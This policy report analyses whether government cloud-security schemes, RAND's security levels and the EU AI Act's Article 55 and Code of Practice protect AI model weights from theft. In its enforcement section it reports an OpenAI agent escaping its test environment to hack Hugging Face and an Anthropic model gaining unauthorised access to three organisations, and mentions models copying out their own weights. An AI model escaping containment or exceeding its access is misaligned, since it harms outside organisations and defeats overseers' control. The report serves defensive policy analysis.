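The full reports contain much more than the public lists. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers the SOC 2 report for July 2025 to June 2026 only to authenticated users. Customers must sign in to an AWS account to get AWS's C5 and IRAP reports, and Microsoft distributes its IRAP reports through its Service Trust Portal.

An outsider who sees only a list of products cannot know exactly what the auditors covered or what they found. Google's C5 report, for example, might describe how a new version of Gemini moves from training to the live app, and the auditor might have tested that step. An auditor might also have included a developer's office network or staff identity system, or recorded that former researchers kept their accounts for too long.

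OpenAI publishes its ISO 27001 certificate. According to its portal, the certificate covers the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, while the newer compliance page lists the standard for more products, such as its coding assistant Codex. Both pages name only services. A certificate also gives less detail about testing than a C5 or SOC 2 report, because it does not list individual controls and results.

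These companies don't mention training systems when they describe their audits, which is fairly good evidence that assessors did not examine those systems in full. They advertise their audits to win customers, so a developer with an audited training cluster would have a reason to mention it. But the developer might leave it out to avoid giving attackers useful information, and an auditor could have examined part of a cluster that the company doesn't list as a product in scope.

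### Protection that spreads to other systems

The list of products a scheme covers may understate how much protection the weights receive, because companies rarely maintain separate security controls for each team. The engineers who run a chatbot and the researchers who train its successor may well log in through the same identity system, pass the same background check and follow the same security policy. If an audit prompts the developer to issue hardware keys to its engineers, the researchers may get them too, since a single rule is easier to manage.

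If a C5 auditor or IRAP assessor reviewing a chatbot finds a weakness in accounts or an office network that the developer also uses for research, fixing it also helps protect the weights of unreleased models.

One public scope statement goes beyond products. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes the company's ISO 42001 certificate as covering its AI "products and models" in its role as both producer and provider. This suggests that an auditor looked at how OpenAI manages developing models as well as selling them. However, ISO 42001 covers AI management in general, so the certificate is weak evidence about who can open a saved copy of a model's weights. The public description of OpenAI's security certificate mentions only services.

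Staff vetting is the control most likely to protect the whole company, since employees can move between teams. An identity system helps less because it only verifies who a researcher is. Separate permissions determine which files that researcher may copy, so a verified account could still have access to every checkpoint. Company-wide policies are even weaker evidence, because the auditor tests compliance on the systems in scope and may never see whether the research team follows them.

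The benefit also shrinks when a company isolates the service it wants assessed. 6clicks separated its government instance from its commercial ones, and OpenAI sells a distinct FedRAMP version of ChatGPT. AWS has gone further with its European Sovereign Cloud, which AWS says has EU-resident staff and is separate from all its other regions. Isolation is good practice for protecting government data, but it lets an assessor disregard more of the company and makes improvements inside the isolated service less likely to reach the research systems.

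When a ministry buys a model through Bedrock, almost none of this protection extends to the developer. AWS vets its own staff, and its auditors sample AWS's own accounts. These checks help protect the copy of the weights in Bedrock and any training cluster the developer rents from AWS, but they do not change how the developer screens its researchers or limits their access.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral list none of the government schemes examined here on their public pages, so the argument that certification improves their security has to rest mainly on SOC 2 and ISO certificates. Those audits may well improve security across each company, but it would be wrong to credit C5 or IRAP for that. Developers also have their own reasons to guard their models. For example, Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* promises additional security safeguards when models reach certain capability thresholds,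 whether or not a government buys the models.

An assessment of the developer itself probably reduces the risk from stolen passwords and poorly screened staff throughout the company, especially if the company is small and has a single network. But there is no public evidence that any of these assessments tested who can copy a checkpoint. A ministry could ask the developer whether its research systems use the audited identity system, whether the auditor sampled any research accounts, and how many people can export a full set of weights.

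## How well the schemes' controls would resist theft of weights

If an AI developer brought every system that holds its model's weights into the scope of a government scheme, including the training cluster, checkpoint storage and researchers' accounts, an assessor would look at every copy of the weights. But the assessor would test them against controls that governments chose to protect their own information. Those controls may stop a criminal with a stolen password and still be far too weak against a foreign intelligence service, so any comparison has to specify the attacker first.

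### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in a report on securing model weights. These levels are unrelated to the EUCS levels and the Union assurance levels.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of measures that RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access logs, multi-factor authentication, software updates within two weeks |
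| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, hardware keys for logging in, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central copies, software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
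| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including cracking a password, bribing an employee and breaking in with weapons. It warns that strength against one does not make up for weakness against another.

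RAND's security levels are based on interviews with about 30 specialists, not on measured break-in rates. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They are still a better measure for this purpose than the government schemes, because RAND built them around the weights and applies them to training and research systems as well as to the copies that serve customers.

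RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements for reaching it. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft focuses on steps that take years to prepare, such as building secure facilities and persuading chip makers to change their designs. It leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

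RAND has also extended its approach beyond weights to the ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) leaves each organisation to decide which of these ideas are worth the cost of protecting.

### Where developers stand

Public estimates put the leading developers at around SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says the same report placed them below SL3. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker thought that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to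 SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4.

These estimates agree fairly well, but they come from unnamed people and one specialist's impression, and no developer has published an audit against RAND's levels. A reported incident also suggests that security in practice can fall short of the general level. According to the blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. Using a model is different from holding its weights, but RAND's SL3 list bars outside services from the weights because of a similar risk.

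If the estimates are roughly right, OpenAI and Anthropic have come close to SL3 without listing IRAP, C5 or Cyber Essentials on their public pages. Extending one of these schemes to their training clusters might therefore change little unless the scheme required more than they already do. It could matter more for a smaller developer that does not yet have basic security controls.

### How a limit on outgoing data works

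The weights of leading models already take up a terabyte or more, which is unusually large for a secret, so a thief must move a lot of data to copy them over a network. A developer can exploit this by capping the total data that leaves the systems holding the weights. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from it, whatever method they used.

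The time to copy a file is its size divided by the transfer rate. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. The table compares an ordinary fast connection with an example from RAND's SL3 measures, in which a server returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour to researchers.

| Rate | Calculation | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds | About 2 hours 13 minutes |
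| 400 kilobytes per hour | 1 trillion bytes ÷ 400,000 bytes per hour = 2.5 million hours | About 285 years |

The thief may not need the whole terabyte. A model often still works well when each weight is stored in only four bits, and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the weights are effectively at most a tenth the size of the stored file. At 400 kilobytes an hour, copying out 100 gigabytes would still take more than 28 years.

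The cap has to apply to all users combined. RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could receive one gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to remove 100 gigabytes, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in two months. Under RAND's stricter example, a combined limit of 1% of the weights a year, removing 100 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model would take ten years.

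A cap is harder to apply to machines that serve customers. Suppose the case-file chatbot writes a million two-kilobyte summaries a day, or two gigabytes in total. As an example of a limit at SL4, RAND suggests that everything leaving the protected systems in a year should total no more than 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model this is 50 gigabytes, which the chatbot would use up in 25 days. Compression would help, because text compresses far better than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests that the most capable model could send only very short answers to a weaker one, which would then write the full text.

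The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. More recent research tends to support the first view. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) counts strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses limits on outgoing data. But a network limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive. It could also make training one model across several sites very hard, because Thiergart and colleagues would require larger transfers to travel on encrypted physical media.

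### How the schemes' controls compare

The table compares the schemes' controls with the measures that matter most for protecting weights. The comparison is this report's interpretation, not RAND's. "Omits" means no control includes the measure, though a provider may adopt it anyway. The column for Australia's *Information security manual* (ISM) mainly covers its controls on software and AI.

| Measure, and where RAND introduces it | UK cloud principles | Cyber Essentials | ISM, tested under IRAP | C5:2026 |
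|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few central copies (SL3) | Omit | Omits | Omits, but protects the main software store | Omits |
| Narrow access (from SL1) | Recommend limits on staff and secure administration | Requires approved accounts and multi-factor authentication | Requires protection of the main software store | Requires control of privileged access |
| Cap on outgoing data (SL3 for some access, SL4 for all) | Omit | Omits | Limits the rate of queries, not the amount of data | Requires monitoring for unexpected flows from containers, but no cap |
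| Several people approve each full copy (SL3) | Omit | Omits | Omits | Omits |
| Insider-threat programme (SL3) | Recommend auditing and limiting staff | Omits | Assessors may review staff screening | Has staff and access criteria, but no programme for weights |
| Special-purpose hardware at every connection to the weights (SL4) | Omit | Omits | Omits | Omits |
| Confidential computing (SL4) | Omit | Omits | Omits | Covers it, to protect customer data and keys |

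**Access** is the measure the schemes cover best, but their rules differ from RAND's. A developer could meet the account rules of Cyber Essentials while giving a thousand researchers permission to download the model. RAND's SL3 list allows no more than 20 people to copy the weights. Most other staff would work through software that lets them run or adjust the model without reading its weights. This would be a big change for researchers, because popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access. Some of the specialists thought a limit in the low tens was essential, while others thought it was neither feasible nor justified.

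None of the four schemes requires **two-person approval** for copying weights. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to security-sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights. These rules would prevent one dishonest employee, or a hacker with one employee's password, from copying the model alone. The May 2023 draft of EUCS came close by requiring live supervision of outside technicians, but ENISA removed that requirement in 2024.

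The schemes' **insider-threat measures** are mostly checks on staff and limits on their access rights. RAND also recommends screening people with access to the weights every six months, monitoring what they do with them, and giving colleagues an easy way to report concerns. It cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. An annual questionnaire like the one in Cyber Essentials would not pick up such behaviour.

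**Confidential computing** was one of the few measures that RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed on. It keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected area of the chip, which holds the only key. The chip runs only code that the developer has checked and signed, and releases only the model's answer.

Current chips do not fully provide this. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depends on the separate main processor, and that manufacturers do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to extract data. The C5:2026 criteria protect only customers' data and keys, so they would not require a developer to protect its own weights from its own engineers.

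EUCS would probably share most of these gaps, because ENISA derived its substantial level from C5:2020. The high level is more demanding in one respect, because its assumed attacker can recruit insiders or buy unpublished vulnerabilities, much like the attacker RAND assumes at SL3. Penetration testers would therefore have to try harder, but a tester whose task is to protect a cloud service would look first for routes to customer data rather than ways to copy a checkpoint.

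### Placing the schemes on RAND's scale

RAND does not place any of the UK, Australian, German or EU schemes on its scale, but it does use US standards. Its SL3 list includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a standard for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information, and its SL4 list includes controls equivalent to FedRAMP High. That FedRAMP requirement is only one of about 40 measures that RAND adds at SL4, so a FedRAMP High authorisation alone would not put a developer at that level. OpenAI's FedRAMP authorisation is at the less demanding Moderate level.

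The following placement is this reference's judgement, and assumes that every system holding weights is in scope and that the provider meets every control.

- **Cyber Essentials** covers most of SL1. Its 14-day deadline for urgent updates matches SL1's two weeks, whereas SL3 allows seven days for critical updates to live systems. It falls short even of SL1 in not requiring access logs or encryption of stored weights.
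- **The ISM at PROTECTED** and **C5:2026 with the additional criteria** come to roughly SL2 with some elements of SL3. Both involve an independent examination and cover far more than passwords and updates, but neither limits how many copies exist or how much data can leave.
- **EUCS at the high level** would be in a similar position, with tougher testing.
- **The UK cloud security principles** have no place on the scale, because they prescribe no particular measures.

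The ISM's SECRET and TOP SECRET controls would probably rank higher, but a developer selling an ordinary chatbot has no reason to adopt them. On this reading, full coverage by any of the schemes would protect weights against ordinary criminals and some careless insiders, but it would not give a developer good reason to expect protection against a determined state.

### A Microsoft signing key as a test case

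In May and June 2023 a hacking group known as Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. Investigators linked the group to the Chinese government. It had got hold of a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems use to mark a login as genuine, and could therefore create its own logins. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel that investigated major incidents, traces several failures:

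1. Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. It stopped replacing such keys that year after an outage, and had no alert for keys that were too old.
2. Storm-0558 obtained the key, but Microsoft could not establish how or when. Its leading hypothesis was that the key had left its secure system through an error, and that the group had then reached it through an engineer's account.
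3. A separate flaw let the consumer key open business and government accounts in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.
4. The State Department noticed the intrusion, using detailed logs for which it had paid extra. Microsoft had not noticed.

Microsoft had paid for IRAP assessments since 2015. In a letter to US agencies, Senator Ron Wyden asked why the external audits required for FedRAMP had not discovered the company's negligence. *Wyden Requests Federal Agencies Investigate Lax Cybersecurity Practices by Microsoft*, published by his office, states that neither internal nor external audits detected the weaknesses. This is a critic's account, but it supports the point that a provider with government approval lost one of its most important secrets to a state.

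It is unclear whether the failed controls were in scope. The consumer signing system was separate from the one for business and government accounts, so an auditor examining a government service could have left it out. The flaw in Exchange Online was much more likely to be in scope, because the government itself used that service. Even if an auditor had examined the signing system, they might not have had to record a failure. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that existing government requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management".

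An AI developer could make both mistakes with its weights. It could leave the research cluster out of an assessment because no customer uses it, or include the cluster and pass because no control limits copying. The comparison is imperfect because a terabyte of weights is much harder to move unnoticed than a signing key, which is so small that a limit on outgoing data would not have stopped its theft. A developer also cannot disable a stolen copy of its model, whereas Microsoft made the stolen key useless on 24 June 2023 by no longer accepting it.

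One breach does not show that assurance has no effect, because we would also need to know how many attacks audited controls stopped and how similar unaudited providers fared. The Lancaster study of Cyber Essentials found that basic controls work against common internet attacks, and a theft by a skilled state group does not contradict that. On RAND's scale, stopping such a group requires SL4, which none of the schemes approaches.

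The Board wanted to keep FedRAMP and strengthen it. It recommended re-examining older authorisations, convening experts for special reviews in high-impact cases, and requiring providers to give customers access logs at no extra cost. It also found that other large cloud providers already had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, replaced its keys automatically wherever possible. The Board concluded that each practice it recommended would have helped prevent, limit or detect the intrusion.

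Governments could protect weights by adding specific controls to the schemes' existing control catalogues, such as a cap on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve every full copy. Developers could adopt both without waiting for better chips, and an assessor could test them by trying to move a large dummy file out of the checkpoint storage.

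## Rules that apply to AI developers themselves

Adding controls on weights to the government schemes would affect only developers that want government customers. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the companies behind the most capable models to protect those models and the infrastructure they run on, whoever their customers are. The UK has a voluntary code on the same subject. The EU, the UK and Australia also have infrastructure laws that may cover some AI developers as operators of cloud services or data centres.

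### The cybersecurity duty in Article 55

Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or individual calculations. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would reach that total in about 29 days. The duty falls on the provider, usually the developer that places the model on the EU market. An American company that sells its model there must comply even if it has no government customers.

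Article 55 of the Act requires the provider to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act. Unlike C5, which protects customers' information, Article 55 protects the model itself. Under *Recital 114*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the duty applies whether the provider offers the model on its own or as part of a system or product, such as a chatbot.

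The Act is less clear about when the duty starts. Recital 115 calls for protection "along the entire model lifecycle", but only "if appropriate". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Read literally, Article 55 does not apply to an unreleased model on a research cluster, however capable it is.

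The model behind the case-file chatbot is already on the market, so the duty most naturally covers every copy of it, including checkpoints left over from training. It is less clear whether the duty covers the model's successor, which is still in training. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run. Developers must also tell the Commission once they realise that a model they are building will count as one of the most advanced, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. This notification requirement would make little sense if the Act applied to no model before its release. The exclusion fits best where a developer keeps a model for its own researchers and never sells it, although that might be the model thieves most want to steal.

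### What the Code of Practice requires for weights

Article 55 does not define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts prepared and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to meet the duty. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Under its final text, however, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance (Zacherl, *Code of Practice*, 2025).

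A developer that signs the Code must first set a security goal specifying which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The Code defines the latter as operations comparable to those of ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the target. This closely matches the attacker in RAND's SL3. The Code does not require every developer to include states, but the goal must cover any "other expected threat actors", and the developer of a leading model could hardly claim not to expect attacks by states.

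The Code then lists measures to protect "unreleased model parameters", which in context means weights that the public cannot download. The measures therefore cover the weights behind a widely used chatbot until the developer publishes or securely deletes them.

| Aim | Measure in the Code | Nearest control in the government schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Account for every copy | A secure internal register of all devices and locations that store weights | C5's asset management, for components of the service |
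| Prevent copying | Access management on those devices, with alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | C5:2026's monitoring of unexpected data flows from containers |
| Protect weights in storage and transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security | C5's key management, for the security of the service |
| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate" | C5:2026's criteria, for customers' data and keys |
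| Restrict access | Explicit approval of each person and program, rechecked at least every six months | Cyber Essentials' rules on accounts |
| Slow down theft through software | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output | The ISM's limit on queries |
| Reduce the insider threat | Background checks on staff and contractors who might get access, and fewer people with direct access | The UK's principle 6 and IRAP reviews of staff screening |

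The register does the most to close the gap in the government schemes, because it must include the training cluster, checkpoint storage, researchers' machines and the copy at the cloud provider, whether or not customer data passes through them.

The Code is weaker than RAND's recommendations in other ways. It doesn't cap the total data that may leave, limit how many people have direct access, or require several people to approve a full copy. A developer may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase measures in as its models become more capable.

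A model is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can download the weights of a more capable model. This is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing something worse than a free alternative. But the comparison is between individual versions of models, so a developer could arguably treat an early checkpoint of its best model as exempt, even though that checkpoint might reveal how the developer designed the finished model.

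The Code does less than IRAP or C5 to check that developers keep their promises. Before placing a model on the market, the developer sends a report on its security goal and measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the developer must explain how far the measures align with relevant guidance, and the Code names RAND's report on weights as an example. The Code requires independent security reviews only where the developer's own expertise is inadequate. The developer must also arrange simulated attacks and test the integrity of its staff, but it can do much of this itself. IRAP assessors and C5 auditors are always external, although they may never see the research systems.

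### Who has signed

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the measures on weights. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Developers that have not signed must still comply with Article 55 if their models meet its conditions, but they have to demonstrate compliance in another way.

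The total overstates how many companies have to protect weights under the Code. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, and several signatories are small companies that may have no such model. Signing is still significant for the leading developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have accepted detailed commitments on weights, and their public pages list none of the government schemes.

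### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office can also have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use these powers only if the dialogues are not enough.

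The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers. This could matter for weights, because an employee may be the only person able to report that checkpoints are in badly protected storage.

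Two incidents from the summer have become the main test of the Act. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the Office decided that these were insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked for more detail in November, including how the companies had changed their security practices.

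Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies.

These cases involve models that attacked outsiders, not stolen weights, but they matter here because both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and lawyers have argued that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If the Commission established that it can act on failures during internal research, it would have a stronger basis for inspecting how developers protect unreleased weights. If a court rejected that view, a developer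 might have no duty under Article 55 until it released the model.

The Code treats a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage as an insider threat, and requires developers to run models in isolated environments to prevent this. An environment that failed to keep an agent off the internet may also have been unable to stop the weights from being copied out.

The Office may not have enough specialists to inspect developers' security closely. In the months before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the non-profit Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders that the strictest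 duties rely on developers' own declarations, and asked for more capacity to verify claims about, for example, test results. Claims about the security of weights would be at least as hard to verify, because someone would have to inspect the storage and accounts.

The threat of a recall may change developers' behaviour more than the prospect of an inspection. In September the Commission's spokesperson said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Losing the European market would cost a leading developer far more than better storage security. After a theft, however, a recall would remove only the developer's product and leave the thief's copy in use.

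The EU has amended the AI Act without weakening this duty. The amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare noted during the negotiations that the delay would not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models. Military uses remain outside the Act, as the Office's director acknowledged in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

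### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. The government wrote it partly as the basis for an international standard from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI published the resulting technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and later turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223.

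Under the provisions relevant to weights, developers should keep an inventory of their AI assets and secure them. They should give proportionate protection to weights that may be confidential. They should also control access to models and training systems, and keep the environments where they develop and tune models separate from other systems. Finally, they should limit how quickly outsiders can query a model, and dispose of models securely when they transfer or retire them.

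This guidance covers the developer's own assets before release, which the NCSC's cloud security principles do not. But it is much less specific than the EU's Code of Practice. Each developer decides what is proportionate for a model worth billions of pounds, so two companies could reach very different answers and both still follow the guidance.

The UK code is voluntary. Many of its provisions use the word "shall", which marks them as requirements rather than recommendations for organisations that choose to follow the code. The ETSI standard is also voluntary, and adopting it as a national standard does not make it law. A buyer can make either document binding by writing it into a contract.

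The UK's *Government response on cyber security for AI* repeats a promise from the 2024 King's Speech to place "binding requirements" on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI. The code does not fulfil that promise. A law that fulfilled it could play the same role in the UK as Article 55 does in the EU, but only if it covered the security of the models as well as their behaviour.

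### Infrastructure law

A developer may also have security duties because it runs a cloud service or a data centre. Under the laws in the table, these duties depend on the kind of service it offers, its size and, in Australia, its customers. The capability of its models makes little or no difference.

| Law | When it could cover an AI developer | Which systems the developer must secure | Status |
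|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS 2 Directive | It offers cloud or data-centre services in the EU and has at least 50 staff, or turnover and a balance sheet both above €10 million | Those it uses for its operations or its services | In force through national laws; amendments proposed in January 2026 |
| UK: NIS Regulations 2018 | It offers cloud services in the UK and is not a small or micro business | Those its UK cloud service relies on | In force |
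| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | It runs a UK data centre with an IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the centre serves only its own business | Those the data centre's service relies on | Introduced in November 2025; most new duties depend on later regulations |
| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | It stores or processes data commercially for government, or critical data for operators of other infrastructure | The critical asset | In force |

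NIS 2 has the broadest wording. A company in scope must manage the risks to the systems it uses "for their operations or for the provision of their services". Training the next model is part of an AI developer's operations, so a regulator could reasonably include the research cluster. But the measures are meant to limit the effect of incidents on users of the company's services and on other services. A regulator with limited time would probably look first at whether the chatbot could fail or leak customers' data.

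It is also unclear whether every AI developer offers a cloud service, which the law defines as on-demand access to shared computing resources. An API through which companies run a developer's models probably meets this definition, and a chatbot probably does too, as software as a service. A developer that only licenses its weights to a cloud company may not offer a cloud service. NIS 2 excludes data centres that a company runs solely for itself from its definition of data-centre services, so a developer is not in scope just because it owns a training cluster.

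Under NIS 2, a 2024 Commission regulation counts an incident at a cloud or data-centre provider as significant if it has caused, or could cause, the theft of the provider's trade secrets. Model weights would normally qualify as trade secrets, because their value depends on secrecy and the developer takes reasonable steps to protect them. A developer covered by this rule would have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the theft, even if no customer was harmed. Under C5, by contrast, the incidents a provider has to disclose concern its customers.

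The UK rules are narrower. The 2018 regulations, like C5, concern the systems behind the cloud service, so they would normally leave out a separate research cluster. The new legislation could cover the building that houses such a cluster. A developer with its own 50-megawatt training centre in the UK would be well above the 10-megawatt threshold for centres that serve only their owner. The developer's duties would concern the running of the data centre, including power, cooling and physical security. Keeping intruders out would protect the weights, but a researcher could download a checkpoint without disrupting the data centre. If a developer rented space, most of these duties would fall to its landlord.

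Under the Australian law, an asset that stores or processes data is critical if the provider uses it wholly or primarily to serve government bodies. It can also be critical if it handles business-critical data for the operator of a hospital or an electricity network, for example. A separate version of the chatbot for Australian agencies might qualify, but one with mostly private customers probably would not. Operators of critical assets must report serious incidents within 12 hours and keep a risk management programme. Neither duty would normally apply to a training cluster in the United States.

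Most leading developers train their largest models in the United States, which particularly limits the effect of the rules on data centres. Article 55 avoids this limitation because it applies to the model wherever the data centre is.

### A certificate for the whole organisation

The European Commission's proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act would confine EUCS to technical risks and let organisations certify their overall "cyber posture". An assessor would examine how well a company manages its security in general, and the company could use the certificate to help show that it complies with NIS 2. The certificate would resemble a whole-organisation Cyber Essentials certificate, but its requirements could be much more demanding.

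The benefit for an AI developer would depend on how ENISA wrote the scheme. If a developer could certify a single subsidiary, it could choose its European sales company and leave out the American parent that trains the models. Requiring certification of the whole corporate group would make the assessor consider the research systems. To be useful, the certificate would also need to require specific controls on weights. Otherwise, a developer might pass because it updates its laptops and screens its staff, even if hundreds of employees could export a checkpoint.

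ENISA could borrow the register of copies, the alerts and the six-monthly access reviews from the Code of Practice. An outside assessor could test all three, which would also give the AI Office independent evidence about measures it now learns of mainly from developers' reports.

Such a certificate is probably years away, because ENISA cannot draft the scheme until the revision becomes law. Even then, a developer could choose not to apply for one. Agence Europe reported that the negotiations could reveal gaps "including those related to AI", so negotiators could still address developers in the text itself.

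### The case for using government contracts

Governments could act sooner through their own contracts. The ministry could require its chatbot supplier to protect every copy of the weights, including those on systems that never handle the ministry's files. There is precedent for this. Britain made Cyber Essentials a condition of many contracts in 2014 without making it compulsory for businesses in general, and the US Congress has told the Pentagon to develop security requirements for its AI suppliers.

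The argument for putting weight security in government contracts is strongest in the UK and Australia, which have no equivalent of Article 55. Developers that signed the EU's Code have already promised to protect their weights, so a British ministry could ask them to make the same promise to it. This would add little work for the developer, and the ministry could claim damages or end the contract if the developer broke the promise. In the EU, a contract could add what the Code lacks, such as a compulsory independent review and approval by two people for each full copy of the weights.

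Theft of the model's weights could harm the ministry. A thief could test millions of inputs to find ones that make the model misbehave, without triggering the developer's alarms, and might then hide one in a case file to manipulate the ministry's chatbot. Criminals could also use the stolen model to help them attack public services, which would harm the government even if the ministry's own files stayed safe.

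The condition would have to reach the developer through the supply chain. If the ministry buys through Amazon Bedrock, its contract is with AWS, which cannot inspect the developer's research cluster unless its agreement with the developer allows it. The ministry would therefore need AWS to get the developer to commit to the condition, much as a reseller may have to pass on a Cyber Essentials requirement.

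### The case against

One ministry has little bargaining power. Suppose its chatbot contract is worth £5 million a year and the extra security would cost the developer £50 million a year. The developer would lose money by agreeing, even if nine other ministries signed identical contracts. Governments could gain bargaining power by buying together, and the extra security would cost much less for a developer that already follows the Code. But developers would probably accept a condition far beyond existing practice, such as RAND's SL4, only if a law or a very large customer required it.

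EU procurement law also limits what a buyer can demand, because contract conditions must be linked to what the authority is buying and may not impose a general corporate policy on the supplier. A ministry could defend a security condition covering the model behind its chatbot, including its training checkpoints, because a theft could expose the service to attack. It would find it harder to justify a condition covering an unrelated model that the developer has never released, which is the kind of model that the AI Act's research exclusion may also leave unprotected.

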